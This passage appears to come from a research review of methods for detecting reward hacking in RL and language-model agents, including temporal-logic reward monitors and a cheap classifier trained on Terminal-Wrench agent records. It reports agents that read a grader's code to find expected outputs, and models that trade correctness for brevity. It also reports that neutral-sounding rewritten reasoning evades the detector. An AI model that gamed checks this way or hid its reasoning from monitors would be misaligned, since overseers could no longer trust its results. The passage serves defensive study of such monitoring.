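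The collapse rate would not have revealed over-collection, because it counts only prompts on which every reward gets worse. A low domination rate is a better sign that an agent is trading one reward for another, but even that doesn't track human judgement closely. A model trained on all four rewards with different weights had nearly the same domination rate as one trained on HP alone (13.4 and 13.7 per cent). But people preferred images from Ba and colleagues' method to the first model's 80 per cent of the time, and to the second model's only 61 per cent.

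These measures can also mislead when one reward is plainly primary. Suppose a language model gives long answers to four questions and gets two right, but after training gives short, wrong guesses to all four. The two questions it used to get right count towards neither rate, because correctness fell while brevity improved. On the other two, correctness is unchanged and brevity improved, which counts as domination because Ba and colleagues' formal definition allows ties. The domination rate is therefore 50 per cent and the collapse rate is zero, even though the model now gets every question wrong. Requiring a strict improvement on every score would lower the domination rate to zero.

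Ba and colleagues also used a vision-language model, which reads images and text, to look for early signs of damage during training. When it found any, the training program removed the reward responsible and went back to an earlier version of the image model. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5 per cent of 200 samples, and two open models agreed on 87.5 and 84 per cent. These rates don't separate false alarms from missed problems. Each check cost \$0.015, and all the checks together came to 0.4 per cent of the training cost.

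Of these detectors, this one is the most relevant to auxiliary-reward failures because it checks whether one reward in a combination is going wrong. But it detects damage in images, and a short wrong answer has no visible damage. The training method may not work for text either. When Li and colleagues adapted it to language models, Qwen3-4B still learned to write 9-token answers.

### Writing the purpose as a rule

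A designer who can say what over-collection looks like can have a program watch for it. Temporal logic, a language for stating rules about sequences of events, makes such a rule precise. "Reach the goal, and do not collect the same item twice" becomes

$$F\,\text{goal}\ \wedge\ \neg F\big(\text{item} \wedge X F\,\text{item}\big)$$

"Goal" is true when the agent reaches the goal, and "item" is true on any step when it collects a particular item. $F$ means "at some point from now on", $X$ means "at the next step" (and is false if the run has ended), $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". The second half therefore forbids collecting the item more than once. If there are several items, the designer repeats that half for each one.

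A program called a monitor can check the rule during the run. It only has to record whether the agent has reached the goal and which items it has collected. In the 200-step example, where an item reappears every 5 steps, a circling agent would break the rule at step 10. The monitor can't check the first half of the rule until the run ends, because the agent might still reach the goal.

This rule would also have caught the CoastRunners boat on its second lap of the lagoon, if someone had written it. It would not catch an agent that wastes time collecting 30 different items, so a designer worried about delay would have to add a deadline. The monitor applies the rule exactly, so any mistakes come from the rule or from the program that recognises goals and items.

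Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) build monitors from rules like this automatically in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*. Their monitors can also score how well a run satisfies a rule, from 0 to 1. For a pole balanced on a cart, they score each moment by how upright the pole is, with 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians or more. "Always balanced" then takes the lowest score so far, so a pole whose largest lean has been 0.1 radians scores about 0.52. "Eventually" takes the highest score instead.

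Adalat and Belardinelli tested their graded monitors as rewards for training, not as alarms. They compared them with each environment's usual reward and with monitors that recognise only true and false, in 12 simulated environments including pole balancing, a lunar lander and three gridworlds. They judged the agents by a task-completion score that the agents never saw. The graded monitors beat the true-or-false ones in 11 of the 12 environments, but the usual reward was best in nine. They note that this reward sometimes used information that their monitors did not have.

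These results don't show how well a monitor detects over-collection, but one feature of the design would help prevent it. When an agent breaks a safety rule, such as the ban on repeats, the monitor stops all further rewards for that run and can impose a penalty instead. In the 200-step example, an agent would then do best to collect the item once and go to the goal.

### Reading what the agent did

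To write a rule, the designer must know what to forbid, but a detector can learn from examples what reward hacking looks like. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained one on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of language-model agents working on command-line tasks. Each record includes the agent's commands, its written reasoning and the computer's output.

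The detector first uses a small neural network, with about 14 million parameters, to turn each record into 128 numbers. Belenky and colleagues trained the network on a laptop in 15 hours to give similar numbers to records that match on whether the agent received a reward, whether it hacked the task and whether its instructions told it to hack. A simple statistical model then uses the numbers to estimate the probability of a hack.

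They compared it with GPT-5.4, which read each record and gave it a suspicion score. The AUC below is the same measure as Pan and colleagues' AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Records tested | AUC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector | 690 | 0.947 | 83.0% |
| Small detector | 442 | 0.965 | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 442 | 0.951 | 71.3% |
| Small detector trained without reasoning | 690 | 0.763 | 22.8% |

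The smaller test leaves out agents that received instructions to hack but did not hack. GPT-5.4 rated these agents as highly suspicious, probably because their reasoning discussed the instructions. Leaving them out therefore helped both detectors.

Belenky and colleagues estimate that checking 10,000 records would cost about \$100 with GPT-5.4 and about one cent in electricity with the small detector. These are rough calculations, not measurements, but even a large error would leave the small detector far cheaper.

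False alarms may be a bigger burden than either. If 1 per cent of those 10,000 records contained hacks, a detector that caught 83 per cent of them at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 83 hacks and 495 honest runs. Someone would have to review all 578 alarms, and only about one in seven would be correct.

The detector also relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning without retraining the detector, it caught only 8.5 per cent of hacks. When they had another model rewrite the reasoning in 30 detected hacks to sound neutral, the detector missed seven. Misspecified rewards can also make a model's stated reasoning less informative to monitors, which would weaken any detector that depends on it.

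The data preparation may have made detection easier. The hacking agents had received a prompt encouraging them to hack. Terminal-Wrench removed that prompt and used a language model to rewrite the agents' messages without references to it. Belenky and colleagues then discarded 34 per cent of the rewritten records because traces remained. But only the hack records were rewritten, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise the rewriter's style.

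These records don't test whether the detector can catch over-collection, because the agents in them were exploiting the program that checked their work, for example by reading its code to find the expected output. More than half of the detector's signal came from the first fifth of each record, where hacking agents typically inspected that program. An agent that over-collects auxiliary reward has no reason to inspect it. Verma's software-repair model edited files and ran tests, as it would in an honest attempt. A designer could retrain the detector on labelled examples of over-collection, but labelling them would require a task metric.
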